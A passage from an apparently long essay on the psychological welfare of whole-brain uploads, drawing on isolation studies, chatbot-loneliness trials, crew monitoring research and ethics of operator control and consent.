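Short delays are another gap in the research. According to *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, researchers have found harm at delays of 50 seconds or more but have hardly studied delays of 4 to 12 seconds. At k = 5, a pause of one or two seconds, which nobody notices in ordinary conversation, would feel like 5 to 10 seconds. So at the most plausible speeds for a fast upload, ordinary pauses would feel like the delays researchers know least about.

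Talking with people outside could probably ease an upload's loneliness, as calls did for the volunteers in the Vienna experiment, if both sides talked at the same speed and fairly often. At k = 5 or 10, an upload would spend most of a live call waiting, so most contact would have to be through letters and recordings. The HERA interviews suggest that these mean a great deal to people but don't fully replace conversation. The frequency of contact may matter just as much. HERA crews had one private conference a week with their families, according to *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*. On that schedule, an upload at k = 5 would hear from its family about ten times in a subjective year.

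### A crew of different uploads

An upload could talk to other uploads running at the same speed without these problems. They could interrupt one another, share a joke, and sit in silence without wondering whether the connection had failed.

Nobody seems to have tested how many companions would be enough by randomly assigning people to crews of different sizes and confining them for months. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions*, a systematic review, warns that much of what psychologists know about choosing the mix of people on a team comes from ordinary workplaces, where people go home at night, and may not apply to space crews.

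A simple calculation gives some idea of why size might matter. Suppose any two people have a 30% chance of becoming real friends, and that each pair is independent of the others. In a crew of n people, the chance that a particular member ends up without a friend is

0.7ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 70% in a crew of two, 49% in a crew of three, 17% in a crew of six and 2% in a crew of twelve. Most of the benefit comes by the sixth person. The independence is unrealistic, because some people are much easier to like than others, as in the Mars-500 crew. The real chance of being left out of a crew of six is therefore probably higher for some people than 17%, and much lower for others.

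Larger crews can also split into groups more easily, as the crew at Concordia did along national lines. But someone who falls out with one crewmate has ten others to eat with in a crew of twelve and only one in a crew of three, and that one may have taken the other side.

The Moscow missions offer a few examples of different crew mixes. Supolkina and colleagues describe a SIRIUS crew that was confined for 17 days. Like the SIRIUS-19 crew, it had three women and three men from at least two countries. Supolkina and colleagues report nothing from either crew like the assault in SFINCSS-99, where Judith Lapierre was the only woman. So few missions prove very little, and the crews differed in other ways. Still, an operator choosing six volunteers could easily avoid having only one woman or only one speaker of a particular language.

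Delays between uploads could undo much of the benefit of having several. If a cautious operator ran the first upload at five times human speed (k = 5) and watched it for six months before starting the next, it would spend two and a half subjective years waiting for company. Running it at human speed until the others arrived would cut the wait to six subjective months.

Good company from other uploads would probably make most uploads less lonely, since they could offer one another nearly everything that friends offer. But members of Antarctic winter crews can do the same for one another, and the crew at Concordia still grew lonelier.

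### Copies of oneself

Copies of one upload would cost less than a mixed crew, could all run at the same speed, and would never doubt that the others were real people. No one knows whether they would be good company.

Robin Hanson predicts in *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) that copies of the same person will form clans, which work together to advertise their members' shared abilities. But he expects individual emulations to care most about belonging to a particular team and proving their loyalty to it. If he is right, a copy would treat its clan rather like a profession or a family name and find its daily company among the different people on its team.

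Hanson made this forecast by applying ordinary social theory to a large economy of emulations competing for work. Six copies in the first laboratory would have no rival clans and no other team to join, so his forecast is little help in predicting whether they would enjoy one another's company.

At first, copies of the same upload would have almost nothing to tell each other, since they would share the same memories. That might be comforting in a crisis, because nobody would need to explain why a song was upsetting. Their conversations would probably improve as their lives diverged, so an operator might give them different work and surroundings during the day. Identical twins show that people can be very alike and still be close, but twins have lived separate lives since birth, so they are an imperfect comparison for copies who remember the same childhood and marriage.

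The marriage might be the hardest thing for the six to share. If the wife can spare an hour a day, each of them gets ten minutes, and she may prefer to talk to only one, even though the other five would remember the wedding just as well.

Copies would also tend to get into trouble together. Suppose that 30% of volunteers would cope badly with confinement. If six different people react independently, the chance that all of them cope badly is

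0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007,

or less than one in a thousand. If temperament decided everything, six copies would all cope badly 30% of the time, and nobody would be in a fit state to help. The true figure for copies would lie somewhere in between, because chance and circumstance matter as well, but an operator should not count on a group of copies to contain one who is having a good month.

Copies of an upload would offer it more than a way to pass the time, because each would be a person who could need help and give it. But there isn't enough evidence to judge whether they would relieve loneliness as well as different people would.

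### AI companions

A chatbot would be the cheapest company for an upload. One copy of a leading language model needs 8 to 16 chips by the forum essay's estimate, so an AI companion would add less than 0.1% to the 20,000 chips the upload already needs. Existing models write faster than most people read, so a companion could probably keep up even with a fast upload. The low cost would give an operator a strong reason to hope that a chatbot was enough company.

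Researchers have tested chatbots on lonely and less lonely people in several randomised trials. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, a thesis by Li (2025), compared a chatbot most directly with human company. She and her colleagues recruited 296 first-semester university students and assigned them to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a first-year student they didn't know. Some chatted with "Sam", a bot that Li's team designed to listen, sympathise and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

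Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to the chatbot, Sam, did no more for loneliness than writing in a journal, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing. The students who texted a person were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

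Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathetic words can't explain the result. Li suspects that people also need to look after someone else. Students were more likely to return the kindness when they were texting a person, and a chatbot gives its user few chances to help. If she is right, an upload would benefit more from a friend who sometimes needed cheering up than from a machine that was always patient.

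The result also suggests that an upload running slower or faster than real time might get some of the same benefit from a pen friend in the outside world. Pauses disrupt texting less than they disrupt a phone call, and these students had never met their partners.

In a second trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers asked people either to use Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games every day for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. People who wanted company were more inclined to see the chatbot as human, and those who did so said it had more influence on how they dealt with others. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming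 than Replika.

The largest trial was a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, one for each combination of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and subject (personal, impersonal or whatever they liked).

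By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were a little less lonely than those who typed, and people who discussed personal subjects were a little lonelier than those who chose what to discuss. All these effects were tiny, with coefficients for loneliness between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

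Even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for initial loneliness, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The advantage of the voices also disappeared among heavy users. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user about 28, whereas an upload with no other company might talk to its companion for hours.

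In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States from using more than thirty AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a day. The two-week block reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03), enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. General mood did not change.

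Most of these people had used ChatGPT for work and information rather than for company. Without it, they saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have typed. The participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers, but the explanation is believable. It also points to a risk for uploads. An operator who made support more efficient by having an AI assistant answer an upload's daily questions about its surroundings and tests could make the upload lonelier, because the engineers would have fewer reasons to talk to it and the small talk that goes with such questions would disappear.

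The psychologist Nicholas Epley says in Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't make people feel that another person knows them, because "there's nothing there". Visitors who think of an upload as a clever program might feel the same way about talking to it. They would then get little from their visits and might stop coming, even if the upload benefited greatly from them.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on such systems, is somewhat more hopeful. It classes the benefits for loneliness that experiments and longitudinal studies have found in companion chatbots as emerging evidence. But none of these trials found that people who talked to a chatbot became less lonely than people who did something else. An AI companion would probably help an upload get through a bad evening and give it something to do, but wouldn't make it much less lonely.

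That reading is based on trials of people who had other company. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, says that students have many chances to socialise and that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as the elderly. An upload running alone would be more isolated than anyone in these trials, so a companion might help it more. A trial with a winter crew in Antarctica, or with prisoners in solitary confinement, would be a much better test.

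## What has protected isolated crews, and what would protect an upload?

Space agencies and polar programmes try to protect their crews by choosing them carefully, training them together, giving them some privacy and letting them talk to their families. *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration* (Pagnini, Manzey and colleagues, 2023), a review by experts whom ESA invited, lists 23 measures that agencies have used, from mindfulness courses to surprise parcels. It reports that researchers have made only a limited attempt to test whether the measures work.

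A measure can help even if nobody has run a trial of it, and no agency would cut half a crew off from their families to test the value of contact. But many of the measures depend on having a body, a crew or a journey home, so an upload's operator couldn't copy the list unchanged.

### Support from crewmates

*Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* followed 64 people. Of these, 52 spent 45 days in the HERA habitat in Houston, and 12 took part in the 120- and 240-day SIRIUS missions in Moscow. Every 10 to 20 days, crew members rated how often they received six kinds of support, such as advice, affection and help with chores. All but the first group of HERA crews gave separate ratings for their crewmates, for family, friends and colleagues outside, for the organisation running the mission, and for the public. Scores for each source could range from 6 to 42.

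| Source of support | Average score | Change per 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Crewmates | 34.7 | −1.4 |
| Family, friends and colleagues | 33.4 | −3.4 |
| Organisation | 27.3 | −3.2 |
| The public | 17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is calculated from the slopes in the researchers' statistical model. They report a decline for all four sources, but their table doesn't include a separate test of the slope for crewmates, and that fall of 1.4 points in 100 days may not be real.

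Crew members also marked their stress on a line from 0 to 100 in the morning and evening, usually every day. Support averaged across all sources was not linked to stress at either time. Support from crewmates was linked to lower stress in the evening but not in the morning (p = 0.90). Each extra point of crewmate support went with 0.42 points less evening stress (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.58), so someone who rated their crewmates' support ten points higher would tend to be about four points less stressed.

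The researchers point out that people answered the support questions in the afternoon or evening. Someone who had quarrelled over lunch might rate their crewmates as less supportive and their own stress as higher a few hours later, then feel better by the next morning. Stress could also come first, since a tense person may notice help less or discourage others from offering it. The evening result rests on 207 observations from 44 people, an average of fewer than five each. It is decent evidence that support is associated with lower evening stress, but weak evidence that either causes the other.

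It also doesn't show that crewmates help more than families do. The researchers tested crewmates separately because crewmates scored highest, and they did not report the same test for the other three sources.

People differed widely, as they did in Mars-500. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for 89% of the variation in evening stress that the model's other terms did not explain.

An upload running alone would have no crewmates, the only source of support that this study linked to lower stress. An operator could replace some of that support by assigning the same few engineers to the upload every day, so that they got to know it. Practical help may also matter. In the 240-day mission, support from the organisation seemed to rise around day 80, shortly after the crew reported a fault in the server that provided their psychological support. The researchers suggest that it may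 have risen because mission control dealt with the fault successfully, though they inferred this from a graph afterwards.

### Choosing the crew

Selection should protect a crew by keeping out people who would do badly. The differences between the Mars-500 men lasted for most of the mission, which suggests there is something to select for. But Pagnini and colleagues say the existing data on individual differences is of limited use for prediction.

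Resilience, the ability to recover from stress, may help protect isolated crews. In *The scent of serenity*, Abbott, Russell and colleagues (2026) measured it in sailors on a US Navy warship, using a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. Each extra point of resilience was associated with about 3.2 points less stress on a scale from 0 to 16. But the sailors rated both their own resilience and their own stress, and people who say they recover quickly will probably also say they are coping.

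Even a good selection process would let some mistakes through. Suppose 30% of volunteers would cope badly, and the process catches 70% of them but also turns away 20% of the people who would have been fine. Among those it accepts, the share who would cope badly is

(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 14%.

Assuming that the members of a crew of six react independently, the chance that all of them cope well rises from 12% to 41%. Most crews would still include someone who needed help.

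The operator has to select people for uploading before the scan. An astronaut who fails a trial can go home, but if an upload copes badly in its first month, the operator has already put a person in that situation. The first volunteers would probably be dying, so few could spend six weeks in a mock habitat, and their mood during a terminal illness might be a poor guide to their temperament afterwards. The operator might have to rely on their history, such as how they coped with living alone or working at sea.

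### Training and leadership

Training together is supposed to give people habits for handling disagreement before they need them. *Optimizing psychosocial work environments and experiences* (Woods, Brown and Norris, 2025) describes research on "group living skills" in 24 teams in space and mock missions, which identified skills that people in shared quarters need to support one another rather than add to the stress. The evidence for the training itself is modest, because crews that train together may also differ in other ways from crews that don't, as the crews of Mars-500 and SFINCSS-99 did.

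People can also rehearse frightening events. In *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space*, Sharp, Kelson and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which 20 men fought a fire on a virtual space station. Those who had practised with light smoke showed less bodily stress in the test than those who had practised without it, but they took longer to deal with the fire.

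Before the scan, a person could use ordinary virtual reality to practise coping with a lost connection, a delayed voice or a clumsy avatar. If the emulation is good, the upload should remember the training. Future crewmates who were too ill to live together could at least meet by video every week.

Leadership is harder to prepare for. In the 135-day Moscow simulation, tension first rose because crew members competed to lead. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* cites research in army units, where group leaders can be an important source of support, but a crew of uploads would not have ranks as soldiers do. Six uploads could choose one member to speak for them and replace that person if they were unhappy. The operator should not take the role, because the crew would need someone to take its side against the operator. If the six were copies of one person,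 all of them might want the job, or none might.

### Work and a say in the day

Useful work gives people a reason to get up and something to talk about besides one another. The evidence that it protects isolated people is mostly indirect. Cikač and Pišot (2025), in *Interpersonal relationships as coping mechanisms during bed rest*, reviewed studies in which volunteers lay in bed for weeks to imitate weightlessness. Only three studies met their criteria, and only one dealt with how participants made sense of taking part.

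An early upload, like the volunteers in those beds, might mainly answer questions about itself. It would probably be better off with work that somebody needed, such as translation or advising former colleagues. A fast upload would find such work difficult because of the long waits for replies.

Control over the schedule is thought to help because people mind hardship less when they have some choice in how to meet it. The Antarctic winters and the 105-day pilot for Mars-500 gave this idea some support, but neither could separate the effect of control from other factors. HERA gave crews more autonomy in one series of missions and less privacy in another. Average evening stress in the two series differed by 0.1 points on the 100-point scale, but the confidence interval ran from about −8 to +8, which is too wide to show whether one series was more stressful than the other.

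An upload could easily be given far more control than an astronaut has. It could choose its scenery, weather and working hours, and refuse tests that weren't urgent. Control over its own speed would help even more, because it could then run at the same pace as its friends.

### Somewhere to be alone

Cikač and Pišot found that companions both helped and strained the volunteers in the bed-rest studies, who wanted company at some times and solitude at others. About three-quarters of the passages they coded described relationships as helpful, though this doesn't mean three-quarters of the volunteers felt that way. All 56 volunteers were men, but their occasional wish for solitude is consistent with the behavior of the winterers who spent much of their leisure time in their rooms.

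*Prospects for Psychological Support in Interplanetary Expeditions* proposes using virtual reality to give members of a crowded crew a sense of personal space. Each member of an uploaded crew could easily have a private room, because another room is only another file. This is one of the few protective measures that would be easier to provide for uploads than for people.

Privacy from the operator is much harder to provide. Woods and colleagues mention research on long-distance truck drivers in Europe, who gossip to cope with their work and support one another. Uploads might need to complain about their engineers in the same way, and they would be unlikely to do so freely if the engineers could listen.

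### Sleep and exercise

In the first series of HERA missions, the organisers limited crews to five hours of sleep on weeknights. Those crews and the crew of the 240-day Moscow mission reported the highest stress in the study. The organisers did not assign people to the short nights at random, and the missions differed in other ways, but it would be surprising if months of broken sleep did no harm.

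An operator should give an upload a regular night, with virtual light that fades and returns. This should keep its body clock from drifting. It would also stop an operator from quietly shortening the night to get more work out of expensive hardware.

Exercise is less certain to help an upload. Astronauts exercise partly to protect muscle and bone, which an upload would not have, and a virtual run might not lift its mood. The operator could offer sports anyway, since a game of tennis also provides company.

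Giguère, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine*, discuss sleep, exercise, diet, stress management, social ties and the avoidance of risky substances. Researchers have tested individual measures in space, but no programme has combined all six. Nobody knows whether their benefits add up, or whether good sleep provides most of the benefit.

### Private calls home

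HERA crew members had weekly calls with their families, yet they rated support from family, friends and colleagues almost as highly as support from their crewmates. Each extra minute of one-way message delay was associated with a 0.18-point drop in perceived support across all sources, or about 0.9 points for a five-minute delay. That drop is small, and in two of the three HERA series the organisers did not delay the family calls.

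The Vienna experiment remains the best evidence that calls ease loneliness, but it lasted only eight hours. Pagnini and colleagues still list the best frequency and length of family contact as an open question.

An upload would need calls with its family that the operator did not record or cut short. The family would need help too, because they would be talking to someone whom the law and perhaps their neighbours considered dead. Space agencies support astronauts' families, and if an operator did the same, the family might keep calling for longer.

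### Counsellors, courses and virtual forests

Astronauts on the space station talk privately with a psychologist every week, as HERA crews did. The psychologist may notice trouble early, and the astronauts can confide in someone outside the crew. Pagnini and colleagues consider these talks, among other measures, insufficiently tested. An upload running at human speed could easily have the same arrangement, provided the psychologist did not tell the operator what it confided.

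Researchers have tested other kinds of psychological support in controlled trials. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Self-Guided, Multimedia, Stress Management*, Rose, Buckey and colleagues recruited 66 graduate students who were stressed but had no psychiatric disorder. They randomly assigned half of them to a computer course developed for eventual use by NASA, and the rest to videos and reading on stress. Each programme had six weekly sessions of 30 to 50 minutes. The course taught students to breathe slowly, check whether a worry was realistic, solve problems, and disagree without fighting.

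Afterwards, the students who took the course reported less stress and more control over it than the others, and rated their programme as more useful. Both groups had received a programme, so attention alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the analysis left out the seven people who did not finish, and the students could go home after each session. HI-SEAS's *Self-Guided Stress Management and Resilience Training* describes a plan to use the course in the first six weeks of a mock Mars mission, which would be a more relevant test.

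The course should transfer to an upload reasonably well, because most of it trains habits of thought. The breathing exercises might not, if the emulation had no lungs. The same doubt applies to guided imagery, in which people picture a task going well. *The Effects of Guided Imagery on Heart Rate Variability* reports that guided imagery raised heart rate variability, a sign of lower stress, during simulated spaceflight emergencies. An upload without a simulated heart would need another measure of stress.

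Virtual nature scenes have attracted more research. Sharp and colleagues found 19 studies of psychological support through virtual reality for space or similar settings, none of which used AI. The results were too mixed to pool. In one laboratory experiment, 18 people felt better after 15 minutes of virtual beaches or Irish countryside. But 43 people who used such scenes at a military base and in two simulations found nature more restorative, with no significant difference in mood.

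Abbott and colleagues ran their trial on the warship over two weeks. They randomly assigned 29 sailors to virtual nature, virtual nature with smells, or nothing. Sailors in the first two groups had four 15-minute sessions in which they could wander through a virtual garden, forest or beach. For the second group, a machine also released scents such as pine and wet ground. Only 23 sailors finished the trial, of whom five had the scenes without scents, eight had the scenes with scents and ten were controls.

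After the scented sessions, sailors' negative mood averaged 13.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 16.4 at the start of the study (p = 0.02). Plain scenes produced no significant change, but the researchers had usable data from only four people in that group. The controls did not fill in a questionnaire after an equivalent break, so a 15-minute break from work might have improved mood as much as the forest scenes did. Over the two weeks, neither kind of scene improved mood or stress compared with no treatment.

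An upload might live in a forest permanently, so a short visit to one would not be a treat. These trials suggest that scenery may lift a bad mood for a while, so it is worth providing, but they give little reason to expect it to prevent depression. The evidence for self-guided digital tools in general is similarly limited. *Off-World Mental Health* concludes that much more work is needed to establish when and why they work.

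### Preparing for the end

Pagnini and colleagues mention accounts of some astronauts on the Moon missions of the 1960s and 1970s who had trouble coming to terms with the experience afterwards. They call for research on what helps people settle back in and how families can prepare. Crew members in the 240-day Moscow mission felt more supported when they came out, but later returned to the level they had reported before going in. One mission can't show whether preparation would have made the increase last.

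An upload's circumstances could change as abruptly as a returning crew's, though it has no old life to resume. A trial might end with the upload moving from a closed test to a wider network. If the operator paused it for five years, it would wake feeling that only an instant had passed, and find its children five years older and its engineers gone. The operator could prepare the upload by telling it beforehand what would change, agreeing who would greet it, and bringing it up to date gradually. This advice is guesswork, because no human group has been through such a return.

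### Asking people how they are

None of these measures helps much if nobody notices that someone is struggling. Weekly conferences and monthly questionnaires can miss a bad spell that starts and ends between them. Richard reviews a method called ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer a few questions on a device several times a day about how they feel at that moment. This relies less on memory and shows how mood changes over the day.

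Richard proposes four levels of monitoring:

1. Before the mission, clinicians assess each person's risks.
2. In normal times, people fill in a weekly questionnaire, and a wristband records their sleep, heart rate and activity.
3. In risky periods, they answer brief questions every day, with extra ones about 12 and 48 hours after an event such as an equipment failure or bad news from home.
4. In a crisis, an alert goes to the doctor on site or a designated crew member, who consults clinicians outside when communication allows.

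Alerts are based on each person's usual scores as well as on fixed cut-offs. Using a person's own scores suits an upload, since nobody would know what was normal for uploads.

Mars-500 showed that people will answer questions for 17 months, but few studies have tested the momentary method in isolated crews. Richard says that validating such a questionnaire in one environment usually takes a sample of about 200 people. Only a few hundred people have ever made a long stay on the space station, and a study of uploads might have a sample of one.

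People also tire of repeated questions. On the warship, one sailor gave so many careless answers within two weeks, such as the same choice for every question, that Abbott and colleagues had to discard most of that sailor's surveys. People may also hide their feelings. Richard suggests that brief automated questions reduce the temptation to look good, but still treats that temptation as a weakness that sensors should help to offset. An upload that feared being altered might give cheerful answers however short the questions were.

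False alarms are another problem. Suppose six uploads answer once a day for a year, and 2% of their days are seriously bad. That makes 2,190 answers and about 44 bad days. If the questionnaire catches 90% of the bad days and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will raise

(44 × 0.9) + (2,146 × 0.05) ≈ 147 alarms,

about one every two and a half days, and nearly three-quarters of them will be false. Staff would soon learn to ignore them.

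Someone also has to be free to act on what an upload reports. A lone upload has no doctor on site and no crewmate to check on it. If an upload running at k = 5 raised an alarm on Friday evening and the staff read it 60 hours later, on Monday morning, the upload would have waited twelve and a half days of its own time. An unread questionnaire may be worse than none, because the upload will have asked for help and received no answer.

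### Reading the emulation directly

The computer holds the state of every simulated neuron, which is information no mission doctor has had. An operator could look for signs of distress in this data without asking questions, which an upload might get bored of and answer carelessly.

To recognize loneliness in an upload's brain activity, software would need examples of times when the upload was lonely, and the obvious way to get them is to ask it. Suppose the upload rates its loneliness every evening for three months, and the software learns to predict those ratings from its brain activity. If the upload has been understating its loneliness, the software's estimates will be too low as well. The software would be more reliable at detecting changes that need less interpretation, such as shorter sleep or a sudden change from the upload's usual activity.

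Reading an upload's brain could greatly reduce its trust in its operator, because it would lose the privacy of thought that even a prisoner under constant watch keeps. An upload that knew it was being read might try not to think about anything sad, or stop confiding in staff who seemed to know everything already. Either reaction could set off the loneliness loop. Pagnini and colleagues list how trust and privacy affect astronauts' willingness to use digital support at all as an open question, even though astronauts' thoughts are private.

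Secret readings would avoid this reaction only until the upload found out. Richard suggests that a monitoring device should process sensitive data itself and send out only summaries and urgent alerts, which might be a better compromise. The software could run beside the emulation and warn a clinician the upload had chosen, without storing the underlying activity. The upload could see a record of every reading. It would agree to the rules before the scan and again after waking, and could switch the readings off except in an emergency defined beforehand.

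None of this would physically stop an operator who controlled the machine from looking. The promise would be worth more if someone outside the company kept the record.

### A plan for six uploads

An operator that plans to run six different people together for one subjective year should run them at k = 1, so that a year also passes for their families and staff.

| When | Measure | Evidence behind it |
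|---|---|---|
| Before the scans | Selection by life history, with a trial stay for volunteers who are well enough | Lasting differences between people in Mars-500, but poor prediction for individuals |
| Before the scans | Weekly meetings of the future crew, and practice with delayed messages | Studies of group living skills and small experiments with trained crews |
| Before the scans | A six-session stress course | One randomised trial, in students who were not isolated |
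| Every day | Shared dinners, a private room each and an elected spokesperson | A link between support from crewmates and lower evening stress; little on leadership |
| Every day | Useful outside work, and half the working day under the crew's own control | Winterers' complaints and one confounded mock mission |
| Every day | Virtual daylight, an eight-hour night and optional sport | Good for daily rhythm, weaker for mood |
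| Every week | An hour's private family call, with letters in between | One-day experiments and interviews with crews |
| Every week | Half an hour with an independent psychologist | Long use in space, but few tests |
| Every week, and daily in bad spells | A short questionnaire, with sleep measured from the emulation | Shown to be practical, but not shown to prevent harm |
| From month ten | Planning for what follows the year | Accounts from returning astronauts |

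The questionnaires don't have to take much time. Ten minutes a week is less than nine hours a year for each upload. Three one-minute check-ins a day during four difficult weeks would add 84 minutes. Five check-ins a day all year would take about 30 hours, and the answers would probably get worse.

Support would cost little compared with computing. At the forum essay's figure of about 350 million dollars a year for each upload, computing for six would cost 2.1 billion. Twenty support staff at 200,000 dollars each would cost 4 million, or 0.2% of that. Five or six of them could work rotating shifts so that someone was always available to answer an alarm.

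Suppose in month five one of the six sleeps an hour less than usual for two weeks, and its questionnaire scores fall well below its own average. The alert goes to the psychologist, who asks the upload about it in private. The upload says that two crewmates have stopped talking to it at dinner. The psychologist offers to mediate, and the upload takes a few meals in its own room and has an extra call with its sister. Daily check-ins continue for two weeks to see whether its sleep recovers. If it doesn't, the psychologist needs the authority to ask for stronger measures, including an end to the run.

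## Who should control an upload's contact, and when should a run stop?

A psychologist who thinks an upload is in trouble can ask the operator to give it more company or end the run, but the operator can refuse. Even a well-meaning operator might run out of money or come under new management.

### Depending on one supplier of company

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, treats this dependence as an ethical problem of its own, separate from the risk that badly made emulations will suffer. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, on which one person is vulnerable to another if three things are true:

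1. They lack something they need in order to flourish.
2. They can get it only from the other person.
3. The other person is free to withhold it.

An upload running alone depends entirely on the operator for company, because the operator controls its only line to other people, and it may have no legal right to even one call. Small children depend on their parents almost as completely, but they grow out of it. Chomanski points out that an upload might have an adult's mind and still be as dependent as a small child for as long as it exists.

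He also turns the definition into a scale. An upload is less vulnerable if more people can give it company, if it needs company less, or if rules limit the operator's freedom to refuse it company. Reducing that need would mean choosing a hermit to upload or editing the upload's mind, so the practical options are firmer rules and more people who can provide company.

More suppliers help only up to a point if they all use the same line. Suppose each of an upload's regular visitors has a 20% chance of giving up in a given year, independently of the others, and there is a 5% chance that the operator closes the line. With n visitors, the chance that the upload loses all its company is

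1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ),

which is 24% with one visitor and about 6% with three. It never falls below 5%, however many visitors sign up. To reduce it further, someone other than the operator must be able to keep the line open.

Chomanski notes that suppliers who oppose one another can be better than independent ones, because one becomes more willing to help when another refuses. For example, a journalist would be especially keen to talk to an upload whose operator had just stopped its family calls.

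### Competing protectors or a single regulator?

Chomanski uses a story about a genie to work out when it is acceptable to create someone as dependent as an upload. The genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but will also implant a device that lets a man called Balthasar change the child's moods and intelligence, or kill it, by pressing a button. Chomanski thinks it is acceptable to take the offer if everyone in Balthasar's world always acts justly, but not if people there enjoy cruelty. Real people are mostly self-interested, so whether it is right to make an upload depends on what would restrain whoever controls it.

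The obvious restraints on operators are licences, inspections, and penalties for abuse. Chomanski doubts that a central body would manage these well, because its officials would be no more just than the operators. Companies might capture the licensing process, and inspectors might not know enough to recognise harm. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's well-being, and he finds little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research participants. Sandberg has suggested giving uploads legal ownership of their hardware and using encryption or tamper-resistant machines. Chomanski replies that ordinary people would have to enforce those protections too.

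He prefers competition among protectors. Uploads would earn money, pay protection agencies to look after their interests, and switch agencies if the service was poor. Alternatively, countries could compete to have uploads as taxpaying citizens. In either case, the protectors would have a selfish reason to protect uploads.

This plan suits a large population of working uploads much better than the first upload. At the forum essay's prices, an upload would have to earn about $350 million a year just to pay for its computing. To leave a bad operator, it would need to find another with 20,000 spare chips and be sure that the old operator hadn't kept a copy. An operator that controlled the upload's news could also keep it from learning that another operator would take it.

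The argument for a single regulator is that the first uploads couldn't leave. A regulator could make every licence conditional on family calls, a maximum speed and rules for stopping a run, and could keep one register of all copies. Competing countries might instead relax their standards. Chomanski himself worries about a "race to the bottom" in which they narrow the definition of abuse to attract research, and he isn't sure how to prevent it.

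His evidence also counts against central bodies more than it supports protection agencies. Child protection services exist, so researchers can study them and find them disappointing, but nobody has tried a market in protection for people who can't leave the building.

For the first uploads, a regulator that sets minimum standards seems the better choice, as long as it isn't the only place to complain. It could require the operator to let the upload's family, lawyer and psychologist call the upload on a line that an outside company runs. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep some of the damages. This could also help an upload too isolated to complain, although, as he admits, it would give the outsiders a financial interest in finding abuse.

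### Did the upload agree to this?

Chomanski argues that an emulation has no choice about depending on someone else for its life, because before its creation there is nobody to ask. An airline passenger's life also depends on someone else, but the passenger chose to board.

For an upload, however, the volunteer could be asked beforehand. Whether the volunteer's agreement counts depends on whether the upload is the same person. If a person can survive the scan and wake up as software, then they accepted the risk themselves, like a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation. Chomanski allows for this possibility in a footnote, saying that such people could sign contracts with protection agencies before the procedure. But if the volunteer died and the upload is a new person with the same memories, the volunteer agreed on behalf of somebody else. The volunteer would have no more right to sign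 away the upload's freedom than a mother has to sign away her unborn child's.

Some philosophers think that one person can continue as several. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes a writer named Cerullo, who holds that identity can branch into many copies, each continuous with the original. On his view, all six copies in a crew would have consented before the scan, but if he is wrong, perhaps none of them did.

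Consent raises further problems even if the upload is the same person as the volunteer. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of people, then deceives, confines and edits her until her goals suit it. Emma is worse off than an upload because she doesn't continue anyone's life. The company would have to start shaping her mind before it was developed enough for her to agree to anything, which Bradley and Saad call a "start-up problem".

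If the volunteer survived, that problem wouldn't arise, but Bradley and Saad's other objections would remain. Consent should be informed, and nobody could tell the first volunteer what life as an upload is like. They also ask for stronger evidence of consent when a procedure mainly benefits other people, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger. A dying volunteer might hope to gain years of life, but many of the tests would be for the operator's benefit. A mind that changes may also stop agreeing, so a signature from before the scan can't settle the question permanently.

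A volunteer might agree to the scan while picturing daily calls with their children. The agreement should therefore specify how much contact the upload will have, how fast it will run, and what happens if the operator can't keep its promises.

Whether the upload is the original volunteer or a new person matters most before the scan, when people decide whether to make an upload at all. After the scan, the operator should ask for the upload's consent in either case, because a new person has never had the chance to answer and the volunteer may have changed their mind.

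### Theft

The best reason to restrict an upload's contact is the risk that someone will steal a copy of it. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg warns that an emulation could suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". A thief could run the copy alone for years, at any speed, and the original would never know. The copy's isolation could be far worse than the isolation caused by restricting the original's contact.

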